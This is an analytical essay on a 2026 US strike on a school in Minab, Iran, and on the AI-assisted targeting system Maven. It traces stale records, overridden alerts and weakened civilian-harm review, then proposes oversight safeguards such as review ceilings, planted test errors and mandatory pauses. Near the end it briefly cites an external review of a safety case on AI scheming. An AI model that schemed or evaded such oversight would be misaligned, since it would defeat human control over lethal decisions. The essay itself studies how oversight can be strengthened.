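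*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing a CNN story, reports that analysts had not managed to update every record before the war. They started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites largely unverified. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, and the Pentagon's targeting platform carried alerts that such records needed rechecking. Three people told CNN that senior commanders had set the alerts aside, and two of them said the reason was "expediency".

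In late February the Trump administration demanded an assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Staff at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, fed the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with many others, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts, and Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, reviewed the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first weeks.

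### The inquiry and the delayed report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The armed forces normally assess a strike in three stages. Within a week they had finished the first two, which assess whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the imagery and other intelligence. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, nobody had ordered that stage by early July. An American official told CNN that an independent investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it, but another source said that both could have gone ahead at once.

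The general submitted his findings to Central Command in April. They included interviews that might have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran, but only a handful of officers could see them. The official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff the report would wait until after the elections. On 22 November the Pentagon still hadn't given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian story that cites The Atlantic. The report doesn't seem to have been released by early December.

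Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would restrict Hegseth's travel spending until the Pentagon releases certain information (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). The House draft would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to submit it to the armed services committee. This deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and it maintains that the investigation is still going on. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*).

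The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. A senior official told Bloomberg that the country "does not target civilians". In July President Trump doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened, but he acknowledged that old intelligence might have been to blame. The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission isn't a court, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its report.

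Anonymous officials are therefore the only source for what happened inside Central Command. Bloomberg and CNN both reported the old record, the separate 2019 note and the cuts to the civilian-harm team, so those three points are the best supported, though the two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people. Each official also has a reason to emphasise other offices' mistakes.

One way to judge how much an organisational factor mattered is to ask whether the strike would probably have gone ahead without it. Several factors can each have been necessary, because the missiles reached the school only because every check failed, and any one working check would have prevented the strike.

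### Divided knowledge

The evidence is strongest for what Vaughan called structural secrecy. One analyst knew the site had changed but had recorded it where the planners had no reason to look, so they didn't know. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone hid it. According to The Decoder, the DIA, which runs the main database, didn't directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked, but pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

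Joining the two systems would probably have stopped the strike, but this depends on what was in the analyst's note. Bloomberg describes remarks about modifications to the site, which a busy planner could have taken for building work at a naval base. According to SAN's summary of CNN's report, which is more specific, the analyst noticed a school behind a fence, and few planners would have ignored that.

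The age of the imagery raises another doubt. The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite image that didn't show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. An image that old would date from about 2019, when a commercial picture had already shown the painted walls and the football pitch. The image may have been older than reported or not very sharp. But if somebody mistook a usable picture of a playground for a naval base, a connected database would have helped only if the note explicitly identified the site as a school.

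Other people could also have supplied the missing fact, because the school operated openly. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target with Israel's forces, though those forces may not have had a better record of it.

### Pressure of time

The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand shortened the time for finalising targets. The figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because planners had chosen the first day's targets before the first launch. Their time was limited to the period between the order and the launch, and nobody has published how long that was.

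By a rough calculation, comparing a recent satellite image with the record for each of 1,000 targets, at half an hour apiece, would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. The American intelligence agencies have that many analysts. They were short of time for everything else a target needs, and it was reasonable to put mobile missile launchers ahead of buildings. But the Minab record had been out of date for about ten years, and for nearly all of that time nobody was in a hurry. A few more days would have helped only if somebody had spent them on fixed sites, which were last in the queue. Several more weeks would probably have been enough.

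The civilian-harm team would also have had too little time to check every target. Ten people working twelve hours a day would need a little over eight days to review 1,000 targets at an hour each, and one person would need almost three months. Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts, but even the full team would have had to choose which sites to examine. A compound in a town would have been a likely choice, because the team's job included mapping the civilians around a target. Bloomberg considered it unclear whether their review would have raised questions about the school, and that seems right, since some of their information might have come from the same database.

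### Accepted error

If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that some records were unreliable and used them anyway. According to Common Dreams, the sources said senior officers had received messages about the problem. Such an alert means only that a record is old, so a commander facing hundreds of alerts could reasonably expect most of the sites to be what the database said.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 records carried alerts and that one in 100 of those sites had passed into civilian use. Overriding every alert would put four civilian sites on the list, and nobody would know which four. Checking all 400 would take 200 hours. Only checking would reveal the number, so the commander who overrides the alerts accepts an error rate without having estimated it. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia called the preselected lists for the first strikes "lists of verified targets"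 (Kaine, 2026), but according to CNN, some entries had not been verified.

A rule against striking any fixed site with an open alert would almost certainly have taken Minab off the first day's list, and checking a recent image would probably have kept it off. This is the most convincing of the counterfactuals, and its drawbacks would have been moderate. Planned strikes on buildings can usually wait, although this plan relied on hitting Iran's naval forces before they could react. The rule is also close to the legal duty to take feasible steps to verify each target, which Human Rights Watch (2026) invoked after the strike. Commercially available images and a note in the military's files make it hard to argue that verification wasn't feasible.

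Bloomberg's account seems to conflict with CNN's, because staff who expected Maven to warn them about stale data had presumably seen no warning, yet the warnings existed. Both accounts can be true if the alerts stayed in the databases and never appeared on Maven's screens, or if commanders saw them and more junior staff didn't. The difference matters for prevention, because better warnings would help people who had seen none but would not stop a commander who had read one and disregarded it.

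### Authority to refuse

According to the Bulgarian account of CNN's report, a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval to go on the strike list. The power to keep such a site off the list therefore lay with the commanders who were in a hurry to fill it. The civilian-harm team could only advise. Its review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory, so planners could leave the team out without breaking a rule.

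None of the published accounts describes anyone who objected to the Minab target before the strike and was overruled. The invented captain, by contrast, refused targets that her colonel then reinstated. At Minab, giving reviewers more authority without more information would probably not have saved the school. A reviewer with a final veto but access only to the main database would have seen a Guard facility and approved it. If she had also seen the alert, her veto might have been decisive.

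### Incentives

Almost nothing is publicly known about what the planners stood to gain or lose. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon's January strategy, which rewards speed and use of AI, influenced any officer at Central Command, so any link between it and the overridden alerts is speculative. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note was evidently not discouraged from writing it. The record may have stayed wrong partly because nobody is promoted for keeping old entries for fixed sites up to date, but that is a guess.

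The evidence about incentives is better for the period after the strike. In 2025 the DIA assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities without being asked and found that they had not "obliterated" the country's capabilities, as Trump had claimed. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that leaders didn't want this to happen again and that the Pentagon "was in damage control" over Minab. The official who said that the independent inquiry had replaced the DIA's review offers an innocent explanation, and outsiders can't tell which account is true. Either way, the DIA's analysts now know that their director lost his job after the agency reported unwelcome results. This may make future errors in the records harder to correct, though it can't have caused the Minab strike.

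### Drift

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, and that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. This resembles what Snook calls practical drift. In 1994, fighter pilots over Iraq relied on a rule that the helicopter crews no longer followed. Similarly, some of Central Command's staff relied on a check that no one had promised to make. If they had known that Maven didn't test the age of its data, some would probably have checked it themselves, though the rush would have limited how many did.

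The civilian-harm review is a more unusual case because the practice had become stricter than the rule. When the people who maintained the practice left, the organisation fell back to what the rule required. The stricter practice had not been written down, so it could end without anyone deciding to abolish it.

Normalisation of deviance is harder to establish. The databases had been out of date for years, so commanders may have overridden such alerts before without visible harm. The published accounts do not record any earlier overrides of this kind, though the unpublished report might.

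### Whether the fault was bad data and not AI

Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the main problem was "not the AI" but how close the school was to a military site. Former military officials made a similar argument to the news site Semafor, blaming humans for feeding Maven stale data. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

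They are right about where the error began. The classification dated from when the site was a base, and any person or automated system relying on it would have gone wrong. No one claims to have shown that software chose the school unaided. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish this, and quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, as saying that humans keep the final decision. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

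Someone approved the school as a target, as the rules required, but that doesn't explain why nobody caught the error, which is the question for oversight. Maven mattered even if its code worked, because it shortened the stage at which staff used to spend hours on each list and led some of them to think that the intelligence had already been checked. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets. An officer could easily take a site's high rank on such a list as a sign that it had been identified correctly, although a ranking by military value doesn't measure that.

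After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Automation can evidently help with this sort of error, and the automatic comparison with public maps that some targeting experts propose might have flagged the school. But the new function also makes the staff's old belief partly true, which gives them a better reason to stop checking for themselves.

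### Whether it could have happened without AI

A similar mistake happened without AI in May 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. They meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved in 1996, and George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told Congress that the databases used to check targets hadn't recorded its new location. An intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand, but his doubts didn't stop the strike. The case closely resembles Minab, where there was also a sceptical officer.

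Later cases point the same way. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) found recurring faults in earlier American air campaigns. A Central Command spokesman replied that even with the best technology, mistakes happen because information is incomplete or misread. Lawfare described the Times's reporting as evidence that deeper organisational problems had led the command to tolerate and under-report civilian deaths. After the mistaken Kabul strike in 2021, The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quoted the view that such incidents almost always result from faulty intelligence assessment, not the choice of weapon. The preliminary finding on Minab, reported in March, did not surprise current and former officials, according to The New York Times (2026).

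So an error of this kind can happen without AI, but the number of such errors depends on the number of targets. Suppose one record in 1,000 describes a civilian building as a military one. A command that strikes 100 targets has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one such building. With the same error rate, the chance is 63% at 1,000 targets, and a command that strikes 13,000 should expect to hit 13 such buildings.

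The 2003 invasion of Iraq opened with a bombardment on a comparable scale before Maven existed, but it followed more than a year of planning and had a far larger targeting staff than Maven requires. AI probably made the Minab strike more likely indirectly, by allowing a small staff to prepare targets at short notice, with fewer chances to notice a playground. This is an inference from the software's purpose, because nobody has published how many targets Central Command could have prepared by the end of February without it.

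Evidence from the software's early use doesn't support the argument its defenders would make, that it can also reduce errors. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) found that harm to civilians rose when American forces first used AI for targeting in Somalia, and found no sign that AI had reduced it. The rise may have had other causes, such as looser rules or more strikes, and early versions of the software may not resemble the one used in 2026.

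The Pentagon could settle much of this from records it already holds, by counting how many of the first 1,000 sites in Iran were not what the database described, how many of those carried an alert, and how many a person had looked at for more than a few minutes.

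## Arrangements that keep oversight working under pressure

Before the first strikes on Iran, the effect of warnings about outdated records depended on the people with the most reason to ignore them. A safeguard withstands pressure if its strength doesn't depend on the goodwill or spare time of the people under pressure. Institutions can test a safeguard by asking how much of it would remain if everyone with a deadline did the least they could get away with.

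Under pressure, requiring a signature provides almost no oversight, because signing takes a second whether or not the signer has read anything. Training works slightly better, because an analyst who has learned that voice software fails on old recordings still knows it on a busy day, though she needs time to apply it. A hurried unit may also skip the course and report that everyone attended, as some US Army units did.

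An automatic halt can withstand pressure if someone other than the people under pressure controls it. Suppose voice-matching software stops sending an analyst new matches after the thirtieth of the day. Her team leader can ask for more, but none will arrive. If he has the password to change the limit, though, the halt is hardly stronger than a required signature. Every safeguard ultimately depends on people, so resistance to pressure is a matter of degree. A good design relies on people who have more time and gain nothing from a faster queue.

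### Capacity ceilings

Setting a limit on proposals before a crisis counters operational pressure. The organisation decides how long a proper check takes and counts its reviewers' hours, and the software releases only as many proposals as those hours cover. If ten reviewers on duty around the clock have 180 hours a day after breaks and handovers, and each proposal needs three hours of checks, the limit is 60 a day. If two of the ten are ill, the limit automatically drops to 48. A commander who wants 120 proposals a day needs 20 reviewers on duty.

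EU rules allow airport security officers to inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes at a stretch, followed by a break or a different task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested a longer limit at an international airport for four months. They let 22 officers screen for up to an hour and kept 19 others to 20 minutes. When the workload was low or average, the officers on the longer limit found a steady share of planted threats throughout the session, but when it was high, they sped up and found a smaller share as time went on. In an earlier study cited in the paper, officers who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of planted threats at first and 87% after half an hour.

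Pace therefore seems to matter more than session length, and a 20-minute limit doesn't stop anyone from hurrying. The evidence is modest, because officers in the first group could stop when they felt tired, which they did after 35 minutes on average. They also had only 20 seconds per bag, whereas checking a target can take hours.

The easiest way to get around a ceiling is to shorten the official time for a check. If a commander declares that a check now takes 30 minutes, the ceiling rises from 60 to 360. Somebody outside his command should therefore set the length of a check as well as the ceiling, based on measurements of what reviewers catch in that time.

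### Planted errors

An organisation can measure how well reviewers catch errors by secretly adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they stop. This helps distinguish careful reviewers from hurried ones.

Airports use software called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw over four years at one European airport. It compared the officers' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

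Officers who found more planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests, so the scores do reflect some real skill. But they overstated how well officers detected real items, because officers found only 79% of those and a larger share of the planted images. Scores also rose towards 90% over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers had improved or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easy images.

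An organisation can waste a good measurement by failing to collect the results, as happened at American airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers there, wasn't using planted images in 2003, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*. It later adopted them, but GAO's *Aviation Security* found that some airports hadn't reported their results between 2009 and 2014. HSToday, a homeland security news site, attributed the gaps to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. GAO later noted that the TSA issued new reporting procedures in October 2016. Before then, an undercover team had got weapons and explosives past screeners in nearly all of its tests, according to Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*. Planted images test only the officer at the X-ray screen, so even complete results might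 not have predicted the undercover team's success.

Researchers who test AI peer reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers have met problems that a targeting staff would also meet. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a first set of 100 errors so easy that the models found nearly all of them. Good errors often required deleting something from a paper rather than inserting a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used subtle, clear and blatant errors, kept them sparse, and included clean papers to count false alarms. A headquarters would also need clean items, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

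Suppose a headquarters plants 50 wrong targets among a month's proposals and its reviewers catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, but 50 is a small sample. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number planted and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, Wilson's formula gives the interval as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 known errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 67% to 89%, so they may be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three.

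The headquarters must decide beforehand what result would stop the queue. Suppose it needs a true catch rate of 80% and plants 50 errors every month. Reviewers who are as good as ever will sometimes catch fewer than 40 by chance.

| Halt if reviewers catch | Needless halts while the true rate is still 80% | Chance of a halt in the first month if the rate falls to 70% | Chance if it falls to 60% |
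|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or fewer | One every 16 months or so | 55% | 95% |
| 33 or fewer | One every six years or so | 32% | 84% |

For planned strikes on buildings, the better trigger for a halt is a score of 35 out of 50, a drop of ten percentage points. A needless halt delays strikes on targets that mostly stay where they are, while waiting for stronger proof would let wrong targets through. An agency that sorts intercepts for later reading could wait for a drop of 14 points. Both triggers should be measured from an 80% standard that the headquarters has chosen. If the 80% is only last month's score, it is itself uncertain, so the next score would have to fall to about 31 out of 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the drop.

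Planted errors can also reveal faults in the information available to reviewers. If Central Command had planted records of schools listed as naval facilities, reviewers with access only to the main database would have caught none of them, and that result would have suggested a problem with the database.

Planting errors to test reviewers poses a serious danger in targeting. An airport officer who misses a planted gun does no harm, but a reviewer who approves a planted target could send a missile to a real address. Software has to remove the target after approval, and a fault in that software could kill people. Planting errors days before a strike would be safer, because planners would still have time to remove them by hand.

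A headquarters should score the unit rather than individuals. Buser and colleagues estimate that an individual score needs about 100 planted images per person to give a useful first indication, and on average more than 200 before it should affect anyone's job. Some airports reward or penalise officers based on these scores, which invites the kind of cheating seen among American missile officers.

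### Refusals that go outside the chain of command

A written refusal that takes effect at once and goes to an officer outside the chain of command counters the authority gradient. It also shifts the extra work from the person refusing to the person who wants to go ahead. In the invented headquarters, the captain had to justify each refusal, and the colonel could simply reinstate the target. Under this arrangement, she picks a reason from a short list, and he has to write the argument for going ahead.

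No armed force seems to have published a trial of this arrangement. The closest evidence is indirect, including the Columbia investigators' case for an independent technical authority and the experience of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The arrangement fails if nobody reads the refusals, and naming two people to read them may not help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to hiring, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The outside officer can also lose the post, as the Pentagon's inspector general did in January 2025.

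Planted errors can be used to check that refusals hold. If reviewers refuse 40 of 50 planted targets and the colonel reinstates 36, the headquarters has stopped only four, an effective catch rate of 8%.

### Waivers that expire

An expiry date on every waiver helps keep exceptions from gradually becoming the rule. When a waiver expires, the software restores the original requirement, so the waiver continues only if someone renews it.

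An expiry date alone is a weak safeguard, though. The commander who suspended the second review did so for only two weeks, then renewed the suspension twice. Under a stronger rule, someone other than the requester would have to approve each renewal, and the request would have to include new evidence, such as a re-examined sample of the targets that went through with one review. The rule would also allow only two renewals, after which the commander would have to propose a permanent change and defend it openly.

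The headquarters must also keep the reviewers whose work was suspended, because if they have moved to other jobs, nobody can meet the requirement when it returns. No published study compares waivers with and without expiry dates, so the case for expiry dates rests on experience such as the O-ring waivers before Challenger.

### A mandatory pause and an independent inquiry

After an operation causes grave harm, the people who ran it have the strongest reasons to continue it. A mandatory pause prevents them from deciding whether it continues, and an independent inquiry keeps them from controlling the explanation of the harm. Both measures counter an organisation's tendency to treat its actual error rate as the rate it has accepted.

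The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without such a rule. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. The US Navy did better after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963. It immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive until it understood the loss, so the fleet could still go to sea.

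No such rule exists for American AI targeting. Hudson, who wants Congress to pass one, notes that the House's draft defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences targeting, but wouldn't require a pause after a disaster. He also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's recommendation to re-test or suspend military AI when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or legality. These are proposals, and nobody has shown that such a pause saves lives in war.

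A pause on planned strikes may never begin if it waits for an official finding, since the Pentagon hadn't published one on Minab nine months after the strike. A better trigger would be a death toll that two organisations named in advance have each confirmed. This would also make it harder for an enemy to halt operations with an invented atrocity. A pause at the end of the first day in Iran would have come before about 12,000 of the first 13,000 targets. Commanders could have used it to check fixed sites against recent images.

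The pause should end only when the inquiry's findings reach the officers who choose targets. Senior leaders would then have a reason not to delay a report, whereas the Pentagon could delay the Minab report without slowing its operations. But a pause also gives staff more reason to hide harm, or to say they can't tell whether AI was involved. The policy could address the second problem by covering every system that handled the target's record, except those that the logs rule out.

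### The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

SUBSAFE, the Navy's response to the loss of the submarine Thresher, combines several of these remedies and has run for more than 60 years. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) describes the programme to Congress from the perspective of the officer responsible for its technical requirements.

The Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last refit, the shipyard tested 145 of them by ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel, and 14% were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been weak. The exact cause of the sinking is unknown, but the Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine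 room. It thinks salt spray then short-circuited the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the pipes for blowing water out of the ballast tanks.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Within SUBSAFE's scope, the Navy certifies each submarine's design, materials, construction and testing, and requires a signed record of every piece of work. Sullivan said that however well someone did the job, "without objective quality evidence there is no basis for certification." Anyone who later opens a certified system has to document the work and restore the system to its certified condition.

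Three separate authorities share control:

- Technical authorities set the standards and decide whether to accept any departure from them.
- Programme managers answer for cost and schedule, and must meet the standards.
- A safety and quality office audits everyone who does the work.

When a programme manager presents a submarine for certification, representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must be present and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. A manager who is behind schedule can't grant himself a waiver, and his superior in the programme can't grant him one either. The separation is incomplete because the safety office and one of the technical authorities belong to the same directorate, and the head of that directorate certifies submarines after a major refit.

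Auditors examine each submarine before it goes to sea, and separately examine the organisations involved, including private shipyards and the programme's own headquarters. The Navy also plays staff a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing as part of their yearly training. Training does not meet the test for a pressure-proof safeguard, but here it supports safeguards that do.

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which wasn't SUBSAFE certified. No certified submarine sank in the programme's first 50 years, according to Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired its oversight committee. The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it looks, because some of the earlier losses were accidents the programme was not designed to prevent. *SUBSAFE*, a NASA presentation (Lloyd, 2006), includes among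 them the Cochino, destroyed by fire in 1949, and the Stickleback, which sank after a collision in 1958.

The problems the programme caught are better evidence. In 1969 the Navy wanted to run the USS Queenfish for an extra year before its overhaul. Tests gave surprisingly poor results, so the programme added periodic inspections, according to Lloyd. In the mid-1980s, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, audits and a senior review found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had drifted as other organisations do, but it found out without a disaster of its own. The loss of Challenger in January 1986 gave the review more force.

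Other organisations can't easily copy SUBSAFE. NASA had been studying it with the Navy for about five months when Columbia broke up in February 2003. Even the Navy needs money and people to run it, and Sullivan told Congress that he was worried about staff cuts.

An agency that uses AI would face a further difficulty, because AI models change much faster than submarines. Lloyd says a submarine takes about five years to build, and a sound weld stays sound long enough for periodic inspections to catch its decline. The Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days of release, but a careful review can take much longer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of one safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months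 on this safety case, which covered one Google model. If the agency updated its model monthly, it would be three versions ahead by the time such a review finished. The paper recommends that developers state how long a safety case remains valid and what would invalidate it.

An inspector can't examine a model part by part, as she would a pipe. Test results show how the model behaved on the test cases, and a new version may fail on different cases.

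The agency could still borrow the idea of a boundary. It could certify the parts that change slowly, such as the approval screen, the link to the main database, the logs and the halt. It could treat each new model as work inside the boundary and return the system to service only after it passes a fixed set of tests that includes old recordings and outdated records. The tests might take hours rather than months, but passing them would be much weaker evidence than a SUBSAFE certificate, and the agency might have to accept fewer updates to get even that evidence.

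### Whether control belongs at design time

Most of these remedies protect the moment of approval. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that this is the wrong place for the main safeguard. His argument runs:

1. Any targeting system has to balance missed threats against mistaken strikes.
2. That balance is a question of law, policy and doctrine, which an institution should settle beforehand. Operators under stress will settle it differently from one day to the next.
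3. An operator who has to judge a suspicious white van relies on cues such as its route and timing. If the cues are systematic enough to guide her, designers can put them into a model. If they aren't, she is guessing.
4. If a situation is too new for the model, a tired person with seconds to decide will probably do no better.
5. The main control should therefore come when people design the system, and operators should watch for signs that it is failing as a whole.

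This is a strong argument for missile defence, where nobody has time to review individual decisions. It is weaker for planned strikes because the fourth step assumes that the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Santoro rejects the idea that such an operator can correct the system reliably, but a reviewer with a day to spare can get more information by looking at a recent image or telephoning someone. At Minab the missing fact was in another system. An operator watching for a general failure would probably have missed the error too, since one wrong building among 1,000 would barely change the totals.

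Designers also work under organisational pressure, such as the demand for speed in the Pentagon's 2026 strategy. According to *Lessons from External Review*, developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. Its reviewers found that Google DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear which internal uses it covered.

A mistake at design time also spreads further than a reviewer's mistake, which usually affects one case. In the paper's example, a faulty software release in 2012 caused Knight Capital, an American trading firm, to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Design choices can also change later, as the reported changes to Lavender's threshold suggest.

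Design decisions don't have to be made within a minute, so outsiders can test a threshold before anyone uses it and then lock it. Control at the design stage is therefore easier to protect from pressure than approval, provided that the designers and commanders can't unlock the threshold themselves. An armed force that locks its settings still needs reviewers for planned strikes, because they can find out what the designers didn't know.

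### The objection that an adversary gains

Officers may accept all this and still object that an enemy who ignores such limits will strike first and more often. A War on the Rocks commentary calls this reasoning incomplete rather than wrong, because restraint gives democracies allies, public support and influence over international rules, which an enemy without restraint lacks. That may be true, but the commentary doesn't measure these advantages, and a commander who is losing a battle has good reason to discount them.

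The objection would decide the matter if four things were true:

- **Approval is the bottleneck.** If a force has missiles for only 60 targets a day, a ceiling of 60 loses nothing.
- **More reviewers can't solve the problem.** If reviewers each manage six hours a shift, five days a week, a staff of about 700 could give 1,000 targets a day a three-hour check. At $200,000 each, they would cost $140 million a year, roughly the price of 70 Tomahawk missiles at two million dollars apiece. They take years to train, however, so a country that hasn't hired them before the war can't fix the shortage during it.
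- **The extra strikes are worth having.** Dropping the checks adds wrong targets as well as right ones, and the wrong ones use up munitions and may turn allies away. An enemy who drops them has the same problem, and is easier to fool with decoys.
- **Delay loses something that the force can't get back.** This is often true of an incoming missile and sometimes of a commander who is about to move. It is rarely true of a building, except when the plan depends on surprise, as the first day in Iran did.

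All four conditions can hold in missile defence, and the objection is sound there, though locked settings and planted errors in exercises are still useful. For planned strikes, it is unclear whether the first and third conditions hold, but an armed force could test this. It could run the same exercise with and without a ceiling, plant wrong targets in both runs, and count how many right and wrong targets each staff approved.
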